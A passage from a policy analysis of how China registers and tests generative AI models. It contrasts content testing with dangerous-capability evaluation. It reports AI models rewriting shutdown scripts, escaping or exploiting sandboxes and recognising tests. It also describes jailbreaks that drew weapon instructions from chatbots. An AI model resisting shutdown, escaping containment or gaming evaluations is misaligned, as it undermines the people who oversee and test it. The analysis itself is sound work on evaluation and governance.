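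| 25 April 2025 | Final national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | No |

The general provisions of TC260's first draft contain no such passage, so the committee added it before issuing the document. CSET's translators describe the February text as the "final, definitive version". The passage was therefore part of the official guidance for companies that wanted to register, probably for about 20 months, until the national standard took effect in November 2025.

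It probably had little effect in that time. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that the main text gave no further details about these risks. The document had a chapter on the assessments that companies had to submit, with sections on training data, generated content and refusals. The long-term risks appeared in the general provisions instead, with no test, threshold or required document, so a company could pay close attention to biological weapons without doing anything that an official could check.

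Neither the May 2024 draft nor the final standard explains the removal. The drafters may have wanted to cover only current problems, since the draft's overview, in CSET's translation, describes the standard as a response to problems that generative AI services "currently face", such as data security and the protection of personal information. Most people in 2024 would not have counted self-replicating AI among those problems, though this is a weaker reason for leaving out malware. The drafters may also have disliked a duty that nobody could verify, or companies may have objected to it.

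Four months after dropping the passage from a document that applicants had to follow, TC260 included risks of the same kind in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding.

Zhang and colleagues treat the February text as a precedent for their proposal. It shows that TC260 could name these risks in a registration document without waiting for a new law. But the committee later removed them, which is equally a precedent, and it has never attached a test to them. The final standard lists a Hong Geng among its main drafters and Fudan University among its drafting organisations. This is probably Geng Hong, the proposal's Fudan co-author, who may know more about the committee's reasons.

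### What registration would still miss

Even perfect tests would apply only to models that companies have to register. Article 17 covers services with influence over the public, and the final standard defines a generative AI service as one that offers content "to the public". Several of the situations that matter most for catastrophic risk fall outside these terms.

The standard contains rules on development, but officials check compliance only when a company applies to launch, so they wouldn't check a model the company never launches. Under the proposal, CAC would usually see the first evaluation results once the model was finished, when it could already be stolen. Zhang and colleagues want developers to test at set intervals throughout development. A safety policy could promise this, but registration gives CAC no opportunity to check until the developer applies to launch.

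A company may run a new model on its own research for months before releasing it, and the Measures exempt this internal use. This may be the most serious omission for loss of control, because a model that can edit its developer's code and use the developer's computers can cause harm without any public users.

**Business-only services.** The final standard covers programmable interfaces, through which other companies' software can use a model. An interface that anyone can sign up for is probably a public service. It is less clear whether a service provided under a private contract with one hospital or bank counts as public, and the insiders whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 disagreed about products for business customers. The legal test is also a poor guide to how dangerous these services are. A specialised biology model sold to a dozen drug companies would have almost no influence over public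 opinion, but it could be more useful to a weapons maker than a chatbot with a hundred million users.

A Chinese company that served only customers abroad would have little reason to register, even if its model were also dangerous to people in China. The February 2024 document applied to services for the public within mainland China. The national standard drops the geographical phrase, but the Measures it supports still apply to services for the mainland public.

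Many leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen family, are released as downloadable weights. Someone who uploads a model's weights may not be providing a service through an interface, and users who download them can remove the safeguards. If the company also runs a public chatbot, CAC could withhold approval of the chatbot until the company had tested the weights. But the tests would need to happen before release, and registration does not require anyone to wait before uploading weights. China's draft export controls on models might eventually cover some of these releases.

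The final standard requires providers of models that run on a user's own device to send security updates when the device is online and to keep safety logs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) suggests that these requirements could become relevant to some open models that customers run themselves, but says it is unclear how anyone would enforce them. A person planning an attack could avoid the updates by keeping the computer offline.

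In an essay described by Concordia AI, the influential scholars Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin propose exempting some open-source developers from duties such as algorithm registration. To meet their strict conditions, a developer would have to make no money from the model and publish its data sources, a risk assessment and safeguards against misuse. The exemption could help bring in catastrophic-risk tests if the risk assessment had to include dangerous-capability evaluations. Without that requirement, it would remove scrutiny from the models that are hardest to recall.

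A company could pass its evaluations and then update the model to make it much more capable. The first draft of TC260's standard would have required providers to repeat the assessment after an important update and file again with the regulator. The final standard requires only an internal reassessment. Catastrophic-risk tests would need something like the draft rule, because a content filter may still work after an update that gives the model new skills in biology or hacking.

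### Which changes need a new regulation or law

CAC could make some of these changes tomorrow, while others would require the national legislature.

| Change | What it would probably require |
|---|---|
| Ask weapons questions in the existing content tests | No new text |
| Require a safety policy and dangerous-capability evaluations for registered services | A revised standard or a new TC260 document, backed by CAC |
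| Require a new filing after a major update | The same |
| Cover internal, business-only, foreign-facing and open-weight models | Amended Measures or a new regulation |
| Inspect or halt training, impose large fines, place duties on computing providers | A law |

The easiest change would be for reviewers to treat instructions for making a weapon as prohibited content and include them in their own tests. They could do this because the 31 risks include a catch-all for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The tests would check whether a chatbot refuses to help, but they would reveal little about what the model could do once someone had removed the refusals, and nothing about loss of control, which is not a kind of content.

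Revising the standard should be enough in practice for the main proposal, since Concordia AI describes the Basic Security Requirements as "de facto requirements" for registration. Redleaf could object that the Measures never mention dangerous capabilities, but it would be objecting to the office that decides whether it may launch.

TC260 can also soften a standard while finalising it. The 2024 draft of a companion standard on data annotation (the labelling of training examples) required at least 30 percent of annotations to concern security. Concordia AI found that the final version lowered this to 3 percent, though it added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk. TC260 would face the same pressure to weaken an expensive set of biological evaluations.

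A regulation does not necessarily take longer than a standard. The 2023 Measures took effect about four months after their public draft. The TC260 technical document was published less than five months after its draft, but the national standard that followed took effect more than 17 months after its own. A regulation is harder because of the number of agencies that have to agree and the size of the change. An amendment covering internal research would take CAC well beyond the online services it normally supervises.

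A law would provide what Zhang and colleagues call a "sturdier legal foundation". They point to a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, under which AI providers would set up a risk management system in advance and assess risks before and during deployment. A law would also allow penalties designed for catastrophic risk, whereas fines under the Measures come from other laws.

Such a law has become less likely since the government published the plans that Zhang and colleagues cite. Concordia AI reports that the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 promised a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work" on AI. Zhang Linghan, whose name also appears among the drafters of the Basic Security Requirements, argues that the government has changed its method but has not given up. She expects it to add AI provisions to other laws and issue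 small, targeted regulations before it attempts a comprehensive law. One such regulation could require a model to be registered because of its dangerous capabilities alone, even if it isn't offered to the public.

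## Do content-testing skills carry over to dangerous-capability testing?

The people who check Redleaf's chatbot for forbidden content can build a question bank, sample answers, keep records and defend a score to an official. Testing whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen requires all of these skills. It also requires recognising an attack that works or a laboratory protocol that would succeed, which content work doesn't teach. China has people with this expertise, but the best-known ones work outside CAC.

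### The two tests compared

Redleaf's content test samples the model's answers to questions about 31 listed risks. Each question stands alone, and the tester knows in advance roughly what a bad answer would look like.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities start with a possible catastrophe, work out what skills someone would need to cause it, and then look for the most the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of leading companies' policies by an American evaluation group, describes evaluations designed to "elicit the full capabilities of the model". Evaluators switch off refusals where they can, give the model software tools, reword their instructions and let it try again. If they do this badly, the model will look safer than it is. Content testers have less of this problem, because ordinary questions give a fair picture of how the model behaves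 in ordinary use.

| Step | Content test | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often the model gives a bad answer | The most the model can do, or help a person do |
| Who writes the tasks | Compliance staff, working from a list | Specialists in biology, chemistry or hacking |
| What the model does | Answers single questions | Answers expert questions, or works for hours with tools |
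| How testers score it | A person or a program marks each answer as acceptable or not | Testers compare the model with experts, compare people with and without its help, or count the steps it completes |
| Who can see the material | Compliance staff and officials | A small group, sometimes with security clearance |
| What a good result shows | Bad answers are rare for questions like these | This model failed these tasks, given this much effort |

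A compliance officer can write a question about separatism after reading the standard, but biology tasks come from a few specialist organisations. For one developer's model, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a test adapted from the research group FutureHouse in which the model fixes errors in laboratory protocols, and an unpublished test from Gryphon Scientific. The unpublished test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain in the laboratory and rarely write down, so someone who has never worked in one could not write or mark such a test.

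The most direct way to score a dangerous capability is an experiment on people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeeded alone and 25% succeeded with the model, the model would have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Such an experiment needs recruits, a safe simulation and a comparison group, none of which a content test requires.

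Evaluators can also compare the model itself with human experts, as UK AISI does, but the comparison is soon out of date. Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and models are rapidly overtaking expert baselines. The Chinese standard already requires companies to update their content questions monthly, but capability evaluators have a harder job because they must keep inventing tasks that the newest models can't yet finish.

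A model that can run programs needs to be tested in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment where it can attack practice targets without reaching real ones. UK AISI built a sandboxing toolkit for Inspect, its open-source evaluation software, and has helped CAISI, METR and the British group Apollo Research to adopt parts of it. A Chinese laboratory could start from the same public software. Sandboxes are difficult to run, however. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports a US security firm's claim that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had got out of a sandbox supplied by UK AISI. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes a dispute over whether the model or the sandbox's configuration was to blame.

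Few people can be allowed to see weapons tasks with the correct answers attached. Nuclear tasks are the extreme case, because states classify much of the knowledge needed to mark them. Content reviewers would therefore need both training and clearance, or would have to accept a score from people who have both.

RepliBench, a UK AISI benchmark, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining money and computing power. UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because better tools might raise it. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. An official used to a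 pass mark would have to decide how to act on such an inconclusive result.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found early signs that Chinese models can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness could distort content tests too, but it is most damaging to tests for loss of control, where evaluators want to know how a model acts when it detects no oversight.

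### Twenty attempts at a forbidden answer

Suppose Redleaf's chatbot refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests, the minimum in the Chinese standard's refusal test, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Someone who asks 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. The next table shows the same calculation for higher refusal rates and a user who asks more times.

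| Refusal rate | Chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1% |

A failure rate of 5 percent may be tolerable for offensive text. When a user asks 20 times for an insult about an ethnic group, he is usually the only person who sees the result, and he could have written it without help. The harm depends on how many people see such text, so it makes sense to measure how often a model produces it. If the text spreads, platforms can remove it and the company can correct the model.

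If someone wants help with a weapon, one good answer from a model may be enough. That person will not publish the answer or complain about it, and nobody can take the knowledge back. Testers therefore need to know whether any determined person can get such an answer, and average results across all users are little help in judging that.

Nobody builds a weapon from a single answer. Suppose a plan needs ten separate answers and the model refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests. A user who makes 20 attempts at each answer has a 64 percent chance of getting any one of them, but only about a 1 percent chance (0.64^10) of getting all ten. With 100 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten rises to 94 percent. The refusal rate therefore gives almost no protection against a patient user, but that user would have to send 1,000 forbidden requests, and a company that monitors its service should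 notice long before then.

Assuming that attempts are independent could overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A model might refuse a particular question every time, so that asking again achieves nothing. But attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach. Wording that gets round a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. If such an attack cut Redleaf's refusal rate to 50 percent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time.

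The size of the test also matters. The standard requires at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. Even if Redleaf's model refused all 300, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 questions with no failures. Content testers are well equipped to run a test that large, but they would need specialists to write questions that resemble what an attacker would ask.

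An informal experiment suggests how wide the gap can be. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers at China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to produce instructions for poisons and explosives, even though both companies operate under China's content rules. The researchers used an old, simple jailbreak in English and say it took about five minutes. They ran at least some of these tests on DeepSeek's own website, where its filters were presumably on. They also describe the instructions as accurate, which is harder for a media research group to establish than a failed refusal, because judging how much the instructions would help someone takes expertise in chemistry.

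### Why refusal rates say little about open weights

Developers train models to refuse some requests. Someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals out again, often with a small set of examples, and keep most of the model's knowledge. The download also doesn't include any separate filter that the company runs on its own computers.

Under the Chinese standard, testers score the model's unfiltered output, but that output still reflects its training to refuse requests. Redleaf's scores would apply to the model as Redleaf made it, and a copy that someone else has altered could behave quite differently.

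A model's refusal rate is evidence only about its safeguards, so evaluators of open-weight models separate what a model can do from what it will do when asked. CAISI, for example, set out to assess the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model with and without extra guardrails. In tests where the model was due to be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Under jailbreak attacks, the guardrails raised safety scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone running a downloaded copy would have only the guardrails they chose to install.

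Beijing has so far let companies release their strongest models with open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that officials considered the danger from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That may have been a reasonable judgement. To make the same judgement about a stronger model, officials would need to know what it can do with its refusals removed, which the registration tests don't measure.

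### What Redleaf's compliance staff could already do

Much of the work in any test is administration. Testers must record which version of the model they ran, keep the questions out of its training data, sample fairly, have two people mark doubtful answers, and store the results so that an official can check them later. Redleaf's staff do most of this now, and might do it better than a laboratory of biologists would.

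Monitoring carries over especially well. The system Redleaf uses to catch people who keep entering illegal material could also flag someone who sends hundreds of slightly different questions about a toxin. It would need new detection rules, since such questions may contain no forbidden words and many will come from students, but the staff, the logs and the power to suspend an account are already in place.

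China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public, under rules from 2025, according to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. A model that broke into another company's network would probably count. A company might not have to report a model that deceived its testers but damaged nothing, so a regulator would want to add such cases to the rules by name.

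Private reporting informs officials but makes it harder for other evaluators to learn. Z.ai, for instance, kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. Colville reads this as a sign that disclosure by Chinese laboratories depends on the government. Technical papers remain one of the few other sources of information. They describe agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that exploited network access their sandboxes allowed and sometimes crashed internal systems, but none reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox.

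Content compliance staff are used to working toward a pass, a habit that would get in the way of dangerous-capability testing. A capability evaluator has to spend days trying to draw out the most dangerous things a model can do, and then report them. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch date has a strong incentive to stop trying early, and an official reading the file could not easily tell.

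### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

Concordia AI runs what it calls China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier risks. The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and compared models from 15 developers worldwide in four areas: cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Over the preceding year, the highest recorded risk index rose by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

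Among Chinese developers, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The indices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low.

Models across the industry did poorly at refusing harmful requests. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent. Four models outperformed human experts at finding faults in biological protocols. Models trained to reason at length were much more capable than others but about equally safe.

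Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that by May 2026 misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this if companies mainly practise teaching models to refuse. A company can improve refusals by training a model on more forbidden questions, but there is no similar list of questions for training a model not to conceal what it is doing. In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform that produces these indices in July, so part of the increase could come from changes in method.

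The DeepSeek assessment of November 2026 is the closest example yet of what a Chinese registration file might contain. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

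They judged its dangerous capabilities to be weaker than those of the strongest models, open or closed, in all five areas tested. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make laboratory troubleshooting easier. It showed limited ability to copy or improve itself.

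The evaluation has three limits that matter for a regulator. The evaluators reached the model only through its ordinary programming interface and could not examine its internal workings. They also found that the model often recognised certain tests as tests, including the shutdown test, which makes the 40 percent figure hard to interpret. The report appeared more than three months after 13 August, the date in the model's name, which would be too late for a check before launch.

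Foreign governments have tested Chinese models faster, though more narrowly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due. The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In the second, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

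| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 attempts |

The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so they did not limit the test.

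The single complete attack is perhaps the most important result, because one success in ten attempts is enough to show a capability evaluator that Kimi K3 can carry out the whole attack. A content tester would report the average, which was only about halfway. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in, but they noted that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited what they could run.

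Kimi K3's lag behind the leading models is only modestly reassuring. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a UK AISI estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier. If so, open models with abilities that only closed American models had in July could be available to download by early 2027.

Chinese companies publish very few safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

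This count measures disclosure, and companies may have tested far more than they published. Registration requires a safety assessment, which companies submit to CAC and which is not made public. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. Weak safety practice also occurs outside China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral). Still, a regulator collecting existing evaluations from Chinese developers would find few published ones and would have to ask what unpublished ones exist.

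### The Chinese evaluators outside CAC

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and that it did no testing of its own at the time of writing.

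Three members do test models: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy. Singer and colleagues found that their tests range from checking for outputs that might harm China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. China therefore already has institutions that run both kinds of test, and their staff could teach content reviewers or take over the specialist testing. But Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

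The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most developed system. Its 2025 evaluations covered seven risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. The lab used the results to place each model in a zone. Green allows routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or deployment. No model reached red. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with new tests of deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

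The zones would help CAC by turning technical results into instructions that officials can follow. They would also shift the hardest decisions to whoever sets the boundaries between zones.

CAICT has less to offer on catastrophic risk but more experience dealing with companies. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT invited companies in 2026 to sign up for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. These assessments look much like a registration test, except that they are voluntary.

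CAICT's interest in extreme risks has been uneven. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as "appeal for power", but an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In November 2025 CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse, but it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. If CAC simply handed its testing to CAICT, it would probably get good testing for cyber misuse but not much for loss of control.

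TC260 is the strongest existing link between these evaluators and registration. Its working group on AI safety, chaired by Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, first met on 31 March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the state centre for evaluating IT security. People who run capability evaluations, or manage those who do, now help lead the committee that writes the registration standards. At the meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's evaluation results.

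The group's early plans are more cautious. TC260's six priorities for 2026 included agent safety and guardrails but did not name biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later TC260 report that proposed eight standards for AI agent security, including one on testing and evaluation. The report dealt mainly with everyday problems such as data leaks, though it also mentioned limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An agent-testing standard could give CAC its first practical experience with long tasks that use tools, even if the standard was originally meant to prevent leaks of customer records.

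To connect the laboratories to registration, CAC would need not only a standard but also rules on whose results it accepts, who pays, and how to resolve disputes between laboratories and companies. The contract between DeepSeek and Concordia AI is a possible model because it fixed the fee in advance and gave the developer no veto. If testing were compulsory, however, CAC should probably choose the evaluator itself, since a company would have reason to pick the laboratory that tried least hard.

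The register would also need to change. Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which studied more than 6,000 filings, found that the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. That may be enough for a content rule that applies equally to every version. But a capability result applies only to the version tested, and an official who looked up "DeepSeek" in the register could not tell whether the laboratory had tested the version now in use.

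## Has China begun to redirect its regulators, and which agency would lead?

No Chinese rule yet requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before launching it. But since 2024, official documents have given increasing space to weapons and loss of control. In October 2026, two ministries, neither of them CAC, drafted controls that would depend partly on what a model can do.

These steps differ greatly in legal force.

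| Step | Date | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | TC260, with guidance from CAC | Voluntary |
| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | TC260 | Voluntary |
| AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | National legislature | Law, but with no new duty for developers |
| AI safety working group | March 2026 | TC260 | None, though it can draft standards |
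| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | CAC and two other agencies | Policy document |
| Warning about loss of control | 1 September 2026 | A CAC official | None |
| Standard on agent safety | In preparation | State standards system | Would bind companies |
| Drafts of an AI law | In preparation | Legal scholars | None |
| Export controls on AI | 16 October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries | Draft |
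| Registration of AI exports | 16 October 2026 | Commerce ministry | Binding |

### Three versions of a voluntary framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers, already contained a passage on loss of control. According to The Standard (2026), the framework could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

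In the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 added that loss of control might follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. It also introduced a way of grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment thought the framework might become a foundation for later policy because Alibaba, Huawei and many of China's leading technical institutes contributed to it.

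TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It includes a box on models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they had done when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores. That attack is probably the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The preface warns that AI has started to improve itself and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads.

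They also promise to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk, which does not commit anyone to adopting them. The same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

CAC guided the work on the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, and one of its technical centres helped write the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Some people inside CAC's system have therefore had to think about models that deceive their testers, though the officials who review chatbots may not have.

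OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, describes a process in which the Framework shapes national standards, which then shape industry rules and finally company practice. This process has not worked for catastrophic risk so far. TC260 finished the Basic Security Requirements seven months after the first Framework but left out dangerous-capability tests. The process may work better for AI agents, because version 3.0 of the Framework has an appendix specific enough to turn into a standard. The appendix would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve high-risk operations, and have the operator cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it.

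### Guidelines, a working group and a warning

TC260's 2025 emergency-response guidelines sort AI incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and set four levels of severity. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second. The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A company following them would have a response team, regular drills and a way to alert regulators. These would help in a catastrophe, but the drills would have prepared staff for other emergencies.

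In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, which replaced a group that also handled quantum computing. Its tasks include proposing a system of AI safety standards. TC260's existing plan for such a system dates from January 2025 and implements the first Framework. Concordia AI thought that revising this plan might be one of the group's first tasks. A revised plan that included dangerous-capability tests would be better evidence that China is redirecting its regulators than a fourth Framework would be, because it would give the drafters standards to complete.

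On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told a press conference that AI faced five kinds of security risk. One was extreme loss of control, which she said required "high vigilance" because of leaps in model capability (Taiyuan News, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). She also said that AI was making it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics.

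Although a deputy bureau head cannot commit CAC to a new policy, she was probably presenting an agreed position, because the third Framework appeared two weeks later with many of the same points. Under her fifth risk, "technological hegemony", she accused some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. CAC may therefore take loss of control seriously and still reject a foreign institute's evidence that a Chinese model is dangerous.

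### Are the May 2026 opinions on agents law?

On 8 May 2026, CAC issued a document on AI agents with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Accounts of its legal status conflict. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "guidelines", while Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) calls it "rules". The Shanghai government listed it under "Laws and Regulations" in its Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026). AlgeriaTech (2026) goes furthest, claiming that agents in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety now face mandatory filing, testing before deployment and recall.

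The Chinese title is "Implementation Opinions" (*shishi yijian*), a type of policy document that ministries use to tell officials and industry what to work towards. MIIT and seven other bodies, for example, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Under Chinese law, such a document cannot create a new licence or penalty. For that, the agencies would need something like the 2023 Measures on generative AI or a higher law. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) therefore describes the document most accurately, as "high-level opinions" that prepare for regulation. If the opinions do mention filing and recall, a later rule would have to put those plans into effect.

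The opinions are significant as a plan. The Standard reports that they identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents and call on developers to improve at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour. They also say that users should keep the final decision. They promote 19 uses for agents and support a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027, according to 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規* (2026), a Taiwanese financial news report.

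### Binding rules in preparation

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would bind companies in a way the Basic Security Requirements do not. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Standard that the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

This would probably be the first binding Chinese standard to deal directly with loss of control, since people's ability to stop an agent is a basic part of agent safety. Its effect will depend on the tests. The standard might require only a stop button and a log of the agent's actions, or it might also require evidence that the agent does not disable the button, which is much harder to establish. Either version would do little to stop a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen.

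Two groups of legal scholars have been writing model AI laws, and in early 2026 both turned to extreme risks. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group plans a fourth version of its draft, which would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures, including those involving AI agents. The China University of Political Science and Law group wants early warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI notes that the two groups increasingly share members, which may mean their ideas are converging.

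Neither draft has official status. The government has shown slightly more interest than its 2025 legislative plan suggested. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. But he was speaking as a diplomat to a foreign audience, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* gives no date for a bill.

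### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Companies would need a licence to export a "restricted" technology and could not export a "prohibited" one.

A large model's weights, source code and other core technology would be restricted if the model met any of three tests. The estimates in the table come from the research group Epoch AI, as reported in ChinaTalk (2026).

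| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 10^26 operations | None. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
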